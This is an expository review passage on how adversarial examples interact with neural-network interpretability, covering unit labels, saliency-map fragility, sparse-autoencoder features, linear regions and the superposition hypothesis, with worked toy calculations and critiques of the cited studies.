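Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, checked the labels of individual units. They altered each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images ten times, once for each of the ten classes the networks scored as least likely. Each change had to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. For every unit, they compared the top 1 per cent of the real images by activation with the top 1 per cent of the 500,000 altered ones.

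One unit in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real photographs. The altered images that activated it most strongly showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network now labelled as birds, and it did not respond to altered images of actual birds. To see whether this was typical, Dong and colleagues compared the classes of each unit's top real images with the original and target classes of its top altered images, counting related classes, such as two breeds of dog, as partial matches. The more specific a unit seemed on real photographs, the more it followed the target class and the less it followed what the altered image showed.

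A shorter version of the study, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), repeated the test using Network Dissection's labelled concepts and overlap score. The table shows the share of units that matched an object before and after a form of adversarial training.

| Network | Ordinary training, real images | Ordinary training, adversarial images | Adversarial training, real images | Adversarial training, adversarial images |
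|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 11.3% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 33.8% | 6.8% |

In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, more than four fifths of the object detectors disappeared on adversarial images. Adversarial training preserved many of them in VGG-16 but almost none in ResNet-18, although it preserved most of ResNet-18's texture detectors. It also lowered the three networks' accuracy on ordinary images by between 6 and 12 percentage points.

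Dong and colleagues went further than the evidence when they concluded that such units do not detect objects, only recurring patches that help to tell classes apart. An attack aimed at "bird" would be expected to raise the activations that lead to "bird", so these images were in effect selected to make the units fail. They show that the units' labels have exceptions close to ordinary photographs, but not how common exceptions are across input space. The experiment does show that, in these late layers, the wrong classifications mostly did not come from units keeping their meanings while the layers above them magnified tiny differences.

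The whole layer's activations moved as well, though not as far as in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. Dong and colleagues measured how far an altered image was from real images of its own class, relative to the usual distance within that class. The average ratio was 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18. A statistical test based on the activations would rank an altered image as more unusual than a real one 82 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the network.

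Sabour and colleagues' images would probably be harder to detect, because their activations looked typical of natural images close to the guide, while those of images altered only to change the predicted class did not. Someone who treats unusual activations as a warning that a unit's label no longer applies could therefore miss the images on which the labels fail most completely.

### Why a saliency map can turn while the label stays

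A saliency map is a picture of how much each pixel influenced a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ of a label's score f with respect to each pixel value. As *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, these slopes give a first-order approximation of the network near the image:

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) rᵢ

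Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), searched for small changes to an image that altered the explanation map but not the label. They tested plain gradients and two more elaborate methods, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path instead of taking them at one point. In their published examples, people could not see the change to the photograph and the network gave the same label, but all three kinds of map shifted to parts of the image that people would not consider relevant.

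A network that takes two pixels as input shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is the larger of the two pixel values, which a single ReLU can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and it classifies an image as "bright" if the score is above 0.2. The gradient is (1, 0) for the image (0.51, 0.50) and (0, 1) for the image (0.50, 0.51), so the map shows only the first pixel mattering in one image and only the second in the other, although both images score 0.51. The two images are 0.014 apart, and each is 0.43 from the nearest image that the network would not classify as "bright".

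Larger ReLU networks have the same weakness for the same reason. With one hidden layer, the score is a sum of terms aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), and the gradient is the sum of the patterns aⱼwⱼ over the units that are on. When a unit switches on, its output rises from zero, so the score does not jump, but the gradient immediately gains the unit's whole pattern. A change that switches many units on or off can change the map substantially while moving the score very little. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can switch a unit because they add up in its weighted sum, as they do in the output score.

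*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) proposes instead that images lie close to a decision boundary and that an attack on the map moves them along the boundary without crossing it. This may describe many real photographs, but the two-pixel network shows that an image doesn't have to be near the boundary, since all that matters is how quickly the gradient changes direction. The measurements of Fawzi and colleagues fit either account. The gradient of the difference between two labels' scores is perpendicular to the boundary between them, so if the boundary bends sharply in only a few directions, the gradient turns quickly in those directions and hardly at all in most others. Random noise might then leave a map almost unchanged, while a directed change of the same size would alter it noticeably.

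### Is the changed explanation wrong?

The altered photograph is a new input, and the new map measures the network's sensitivity at that input. If the network is sensitive to different pixels there, an unchanged map would be inaccurate. Both maps of the two-pixel network are correct in that each measures sensitivity at its own input. Ghorbani and colleagues did not claim that saliency methods are broken.

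One way to test this defence is to keep the saliency method and change the network. If the method were at fault, its maps should be equally poor for every network. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the gradients of ordinary networks barely relate to the image, while those of robust networks show structures visible in it, such as the outline of a dog. It argues that this holds for robust networks generally and is not just a side effect of adversarial training. So at least some of the disorder in ordinary networks' maps comes from the networks themselves.

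A linear classifier with its threshold at zero suggests why robustness would have this effect. Its gradient map is its weight vector w for every image, and the distance from an image x to the boundary is ‖x‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and w. If the boundary is only 1/55 of the image's length away, as is typical for random weights and a CIFAR-10 image, the map is at 89 degrees to the image and looks nothing like it. For the boundary to be at least half the image's length away, the angle must be at most 60 degrees. A deep network is linear only over short distances, so this is only a rough guide.

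The same calculation gives reason to be cautious about maps that look good. A robust classifier's map has to resemble the image to some degree, whether or not a person would approve of how the classifier uses the image. People who rate a map as meaningful are judging this resemblance, not whether the map describes the network correctly.

A better objection to the defence is that few people want to know the slope at one exact point. A doctor looking at a saliency map of a scan wants to know what the diagnosis depended on, and would expect the same answer for a second scan that looks identical. In the two-pixel network, the useful explanation is that either pixel is enough, and neither map shows this. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image comes closer. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel, the average gradients of the two images are about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53).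 The averaged map is stable because it describes a neighbourhood rather than a single point.

Unit labels can be defended in a similar way, by narrowing "this unit detects birds' heads", which Dong and colleagues' experiment contradicts, to "this unit responds to birds' heads in photographs", which can still be true. Their adversarial training did make a layer's activations more stable. In the 2017 version, the distance ratio fell from between 1.07 and 1.34 to about 0.98 in all three networks, while accuracy dropped by 2 to 5 percentage points. But the training directly penalised differences between the activations of an image and its altered copy, so much of this improvement only shows that the training reduced what it penalised.

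### Directions learned by sparse autoencoders

Much current work on interpretability labels neither units nor pixels, but directions found by a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activation vector e from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, called a feature, has the form

zₖ = σ(wₖ · (e − b) + cₖ)

where σ is an activation function and the weights and constants come from training. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the evidence on these features as inconclusive. They cite three papers that found them more interpretable than single units, and five from 2025 and 2026 that describe them as fragile or unstable. Instability can mean different things here, such as a feature that changes its meaning when the image changes slightly, or one that does not reappear when someone trains a second autoencoder.

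Some fragility under small changes follows from the formula. If two images have activations a distance D apart, the weighted sums behind feature k differ by at most ‖wₖ‖ · D. An image whose activations nearly match another's must therefore produce nearly the same features, however clean those features look on ordinary photographs. An autoencoder can also add fragility. Some designs keep only the largest features and set the rest to zero, so if two features are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny change in e can switch which one is kept, as in the two-pixel network.

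Before asking whether a feature keeps its meaning, one needs a way to tell what it means and how clearly. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the available scores agree. They adapted a score from language models to images:

1. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every patch.
2. For each feature, they gave a language model the captions and activations for five strongly activating images, and asked for the common concept.
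3. They gave the model that concept with the captions of ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, and asked it to predict the activation of every patch.
4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

They applied this score and several established ones to three autoencoder designs, three image networks and three image collections. The table shows each design's average results over the nine combinations of network and collection. The last column is the monosemanticity score, which rates a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it.

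| Design | Features active | Prediction from captions | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | about 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The matching-pursuit autoencoders had the most interpretable features by one score and the least interpretable by the other. Over all 27 combinations, the two scores were not clearly correlated, and neither was closely related to how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. Reconstruction was accurate throughout, recovering 89 to 99 per cent of the variance, so it is not evidence that the features are interpretable.

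Chiaburu and colleagues found strong correlations between three pairs of scores. Two of them ran against the theory behind sparse autoencoders, which predicts that rarely active features have directions nearly perpendicular to one another. But these correlations may reflect little more than differences among the three designs. The share of active features hardly varies within a design, so any correlation with it effectively compares three groups.

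Some evidence supports the caption score. It dropped to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions, and it correlated at 0.62 with the scores of people who did the same task. But the comparison with people used only two features and 14 images, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Captions also leave out visual detail, so a clear feature could score low because the captions describe it poorly. Without a score that researchers can trust on unaltered images, it will be hard to measure how much meaning a feature loses on altered ones.

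### Linear regions instead of directions

In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed analyzing a ReLU network through the flat-sided regions into which it divides its activation space. A direction has a fixed effect within one region but can have a different effect in another. Even lengthening an activation vector without changing its direction can change how the network processes it. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's classification became "cheetah".

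Black and colleagues identified each block by a code listing which later units are on and which are off. Neighbouring blocks have codes that differ in one entry, and they usually treat activations similarly. The researchers therefore suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby blocks, and tested three predictions on the image network InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2.

The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several regions with one meaning each. They grouped similar activations, and most groups had a single evident meaning, such as one type of animal. Grouping the on-off codes also worked, although these codes leave out the sizes of the activations. However, a standard method for finding directions also found some that kept one meaning across many blocks, so the result is not evidence against directions in general.

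The second prediction was that the walls between blocks would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true in the trained InceptionV1 but not in an untrained copy. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance, and it grew in layers closer to the output.

The third prediction was less accurate. If dense walls mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, the network's answer should change where an activation vector crosses many of them. When Black and colleagues shrank the vectors, they found a dense shell of walls roughly halfway to zero. But when they lengthened the vectors, the answer often changed where there were few walls.

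The approach is difficult to apply because there are far too many blocks to examine one by one, and a description that holds only locally is much harder to use than a direction that means the same thing everywhere. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gain was worth the difficulty, and had found no way to break a network down into regions that people could understand separately. Researchers have continued to search for directions, and Chiaburu and colleagues call sparse autoencoders a popular tool. But they also cite work from 2026 in favor of studying whole curved surfaces of activations instead of single directions, so the doubt that Black and colleagues raised is still current.

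Black and colleagues also left open whether adversarial examples work by moving an image across unusually many boundaries between the network's linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found more linear pieces along adversarial directions, which is consistent with this idea, but the count cannot confirm it if the slopes on either side of the boundaries are nearly the same.

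## Varying how many features share the same dimensions

Szegedy and colleagues reported their two findings side by side but did not connect them. Superposition may link them. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated features, and a change that slightly activates many features can add up to a large false signal for another one. Researchers have tested this idea mostly in small artificial networks, where they can choose the number of features and control how much they overlap.

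### Storing five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a list of numbers and then recover it. Each number in the list x stands for the strength of one feature, such as a curve or a floppy ear. There are n features but only m hidden units, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

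Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction in activation space that represents feature i. To recover the feature, the network computes how far h lies along that direction, adds a constant bᵢ and sets negative results to zero. The inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the interference between features i and j, which is the false reading for feature i that feature j produces at full strength.

The amount of superposition depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent (zero) in a given example. In one experiment, a network was trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored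 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Overlap causes little error when features are rare, because two overlapping features seldom occur together. If only one is present, the ReLU removes any negative interference, which is why opposite pairs work so well. A negative constant bᵢ removes small positive interference too. Without the final ReLU, storing more features than dimensions would not have reduced the network's error, however rare the features were.

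The hidden layer of this network has no activation function, so there is no particular reason for features to line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with ten features and five hidden ReLU units. When each feature was present in at least half of the examples, every unit represented exactly one feature. As the features became rarer, more units represented several, and all five did once each feature was present in only 5 to 8 per cent of examples.

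### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose 100 features have directions of length 1, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. For any one feature, the squares of its overlaps with all 100 directions add up to 100/20 = 5. Its overlap with itself contributes 1 and the other 99 contribute the remaining 4, so a typical overlap between two different features is √(4/99), or about 0.2.

Ignoring the ReLU and the constants, a change r to the input shifts the reading of feature i by

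⟨wᵢ, Wr⟩ = Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ rⱼ

For a change of length ε, the shift is largest when each rⱼ is proportional to the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. It then equals

ε · √(Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²) = √(100/20) · ε ≈ 2.24ε

Without overlap, an attacker could shift the reading of feature i by at most ε, and only by changing the feature itself. With overlap, about 1.79ε of the largest shift comes from the other 99 features, each of which typically changes by 0.09ε. An attacker who left feature i alone could still shift its reading by 2ε.

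Overlap also makes the reading more sensitive to random noise. A random change of length ε typically shifts the reading by 0.22ε with overlap and 0.1ε without. In both cases, the best directed change of the same length shifts it ten times as much, because this ratio depends only on the number of inputs. So in this linear calculation, overlap cannot explain why networks withstand noise so much better than directed changes. The ReLU and the negative constants may widen the gap, because together they remove small readings, including most random interference, but let a large coordinated signal through.

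Elhage and colleagues attacked their trained networks with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient descent worked poorly when features were very sparse, because most of the ReLUs were off and had zero gradient, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly from W and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They measured features per dimension as the sum of the squared weights in W, which is roughly the number of stored features, divided by m, the number of hidden units.

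More training data would not necessarily remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. In the concentric spheres problem, by contrast, enough examples eliminated the simpler network's errors. Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are convincing explanations that do not involve it.

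### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They used a more standard attack, which adds a little noise to the input and then takes one gradient step. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in 10 to 100 per cent of examples. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

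The formula printed in their paper divides the squared weights by the number of features, 100, instead of the number of hidden units, 20. If the network stored all 100 features with directions of length 1, the printed formula would give 1, while dividing by 20 would give 5. They treat values above 1 as a sign of superposition, which makes sense only when dividing by the number of hidden units, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the results.

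Making features rarer changes the inputs on which the networks are tested, as well as how much the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in inputs should make the sparse networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are on for an attack to act through. They also trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary networks and were less vulnerable. In the pair they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

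Since sparsity was held fixed, rarer features cannot explain this difference. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so adversarial training may also improve robustness in ways other than reducing overlap. In a brief earlier test, Elhage and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but they needed changes 80 per cent as large as the input to eliminate it.

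Researchers cannot directly measure how much features overlap in a full-size network, because nobody knows the features in advance. Gorton and Lewis measured how well sparse autoencoders could rebuild a layer's activations. They used one ordinary ImageNet network and three that others had trained to withstand changes of Euclidean length 1, 3 or 5. Autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 features at a time rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, and said they could not think of another change to the networks that would have the same effect.

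Robust networks may simply activate fewer features per image. Suppose two layers each have 20 dimensions and 20 perpendicular features, but a typical image activates five features in one layer and 15 in the other. An autoencoder limited to eight features can rebuild the first layer's activations exactly but not the second's, even though neither layer is in superposition. Adversarial training could produce this difference by making a network ignore faint details.

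The paper calls its networks ResNet-18s, but the widths it gives for their four stages (256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048) are those of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks may hold whichever widths are correct, but any estimate of how crowded the features are depends on the width.

Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoders' features than clean ones. In the last stage, an average of 351 features were active after an attack with many gradient steps, compared with 126 for clean images. This would be expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But an attack with a single step raised the average only to 128. The larger increase might also occur because an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs needs more features to describe any unfamiliar activations.

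### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a problem in which the correct answer is known even after an attack. Each input contains one or more numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input x into m numbers, fewer than the number of classes, and then computes a score for each class:

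h = W₁x  and  z = W₂h

Row c of W₂, written u_c, is the direction along which the network reads the evidence for class c. For a change r of fixed length, the best way to raise the score of a target class t relative to a source class s is to make r proportional to

W₁ᵀ(uₜ − uₛ)

In the trained networks, the evidence for each class c enters the hidden layer along nearly a single direction, u_c. The formula therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between u_c and uₜ − uₛ.

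An example with three classes in two dimensions, adapted from the paper, shows why the arrangement matters. Class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the push is zero, and the attack only lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises it for class 2. A change of length ε then shifts both the true difference between the two totals and the network's score difference by 1.41ε.

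If class 3 instead has direction (0.71, −0.71), its overlap with the push is −1.41, and the attack mostly lowers the evidence for class 3, which is irrelevant to whether class 1 or class 2 has the larger total. A change of the same length now shifts the true difference by only ε but the network's score difference by 2ε, so the network can change its answer while the correct answer stays the same.

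Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare attacks given by the formula with attacks found by repeated gradient steps. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0.

This close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because in a linear network W₁ᵀ(uₜ − uₛ) is the gradient of the score difference whether or not the class directions overlap. A search that follows the gradient should find it in both cases. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

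The experiments that varied the overlap are more persuasive. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The table shows robust accuracy against attacks of size 0.2 as the number of classes per dimension increased.

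| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, because the correct class must have a larger total than every other class. But in the table, a network with eight classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1 per cent, while one with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2 per cent. The shortage of dimensions must therefore account for much of the drop.

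### When two networks share an attack

The attack formula depends only on inner products, so rotating the hidden layer's axes does not change the best attack. Two networks with different units can therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks, provided their features have the same relative arrangement. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks whose units match poorly.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three kinds of data. In the first, evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together. In the third, classes formed a circle, and neighbouring classes often appeared together. They expected the networks to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere least, so stronger correlations would leave fewer possible arrangements.

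For six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between two networks' patterns of overlap averaged 0.18 with independent classes, 0.47 with pairs and 0.92 with the circle, where 1 means identical patterns. The share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose in the same order, from 5 to 33 to 98 per cent. With 30 or 90 classes, pairing raised the similarity only from 0.17 to about 0.25.

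The networks trained on independent classes all learned the same task but shared hardly any weaknesses. On this account, adversarial examples transfer between image networks because certain features tend to occur together in photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that superposition can also explain the retraining experiment, because the adversarial changes activate combinations of features that are themselves useful.

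### Narrowing the last layer of an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, image networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they recorded how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's score, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the source and target classes because an attack has to move those scores in a known direction anyway.

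On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the two patterns was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation also fell as the layer gained dimensions on three other image collections and in two other network designs.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable in a very narrow layer. With two dimensions, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so any movement towards the target class affects the other classes in a roughly similar way. If the class directions were evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation would be about the cosine of the angle between the actual movement and the predicted one. Movements in random directions within 90 degrees of the prediction would then have an average correlation of about 0.64. The measured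 correlation of 0.89 is higher than 0.64, which is the proper baseline here rather than zero.

A wider layer made the class directions much closer to perpendicular, reducing the average size of their overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but hardly improved robustness. The next table gives the transformers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. "Corrupted images" have ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

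| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of limited capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images improved with width and accuracy under attack did not. But they are also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause. Under attack, the two-dimensional version still correctly classified about 20 per cent of the images it had originally got right, compared with only about 15 per cent for the ten-dimensional version. Removing the overlap eliminated adversarial examples in the artificial problem, whereas nearly all of them remained in the transformers.

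Features could still overlap in the earlier layers, where the researchers did not measure overlap in this way. If they do, the class directions help predict which other scores an attack will disturb, but the attack succeeds because of something elsewhere in the network.

Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. The transformers' final representation has 384 dimensions, but stronger weight decay reduced the number needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation from 29 to six. As this number fell, the correlation between the predicted and actual attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Standard ImageNet classifiers have another source of overlap when they compute 1,000 class scores from a few hundred dimensions.

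### Does robustness always require less superposition?

If interference causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that whether it does depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. The study estimated how many units a layer would need to represent its features without interference. It based this estimate on the Shannon entropy of a sparse autoencoder's features, which measures how evenly activity is spread across them. A layer counted as in superposition if the estimate was larger than its actual number of units.

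*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training reduced the number of effective features when the task was difficult for the network, but could increase it when the network had capacity to spare. Robustness improved even when the number increased, which contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a network becomes more robust only by storing fewer features in the same space.

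A more flexible version of the hypothesis could still be true, because the toy models suggest that vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as their number. A robust network might store more features but keep the important ones away from directions that affect its decision. However, this version is hard to refute unless researchers can measure the arrangement. If greater robustness can go with more overlap, less overlap or a different pattern of overlap, counting features cannot test the hypothesis. The new measure also relies on autoencoders, so it may share some problems with Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction test.

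### One cause for both findings of 2013?

In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, making features rarer caused units that had responded to one feature to respond to several, and also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. This is the best argument that the two properties have a common cause. But the researchers observed these effects in two different versions of the network. The version whose vulnerability they measured had no ReLUs on its hidden units, and its vulnerability depended only on WᵀW. Rotating the hidden axes leaves WᵀW unchanged but can change which features each unit responds to.

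Mixed units are not proof of superposition. If two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of a two-unit layer, both units respond to both features, but there is no interference for an attacker to exploit. Someone inspecting only the units could not distinguish this layer from one with more features than units.

Superposition makes a useful prediction about the first finding. If features overlap and do not line up with units, the sparse combinations of units that these search methods find should have clearer meanings than individual units. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for this, including evidence from the word vectors that Szegedy and colleagues used as a parallel. In one study, people were asked to pick out the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57 per cent of the time when the groups came from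 the original coordinates, and 71 per cent when the groups came from a sparse code of the same vectors.

Klindt and colleagues also tested whether features add together inside an image network. They added the activations for a picture of a dog to those for a picture of a cat, and the sum resembled the activations for a picture of both animals. They found similar results for ten examples, but no such effect in the pixels themselves. These results fit the idea that a layer stores features as directions that add together, but they do not show that the layer has more features than dimensions.

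Neither finding of 2013 requires superposition. Clusters of similar images can make random directions look meaningful even in a layer with perfectly clear units. The linear digit classifier has plenty of space, with ten class directions in 784 dimensions, but with weak weight decay it failed at almost the same distortion as the sigmoid networks. Sabour and colleagues could give one photograph the activations of another in a network with random weights, which had not learned any features to store. Stevinson and colleagues say that their experiments show superposition to be sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary. They suggest that it may matter most where capacity is scarce, because an attack succeeds through whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

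Attacks are also unusually simple in the toy models because each input number is a feature or a piece of evidence for one class, and an attacker can adjust each one separately. In a photograph, one pixel affects many features at once, and the earlier layers determine whether a small change to the pixels can produce the combination of features an attacker needs.

A direct test would change the amount of superposition in a full-size network while keeping its training data, accuracy and training method the same, and then measure the distance to the nearest misclassified image. Gorton and Lewis say no method for this exists yet. Adversarial training changes robustness directly, and narrowing a layer forces features to overlap but also reduces the information that reaches the output.
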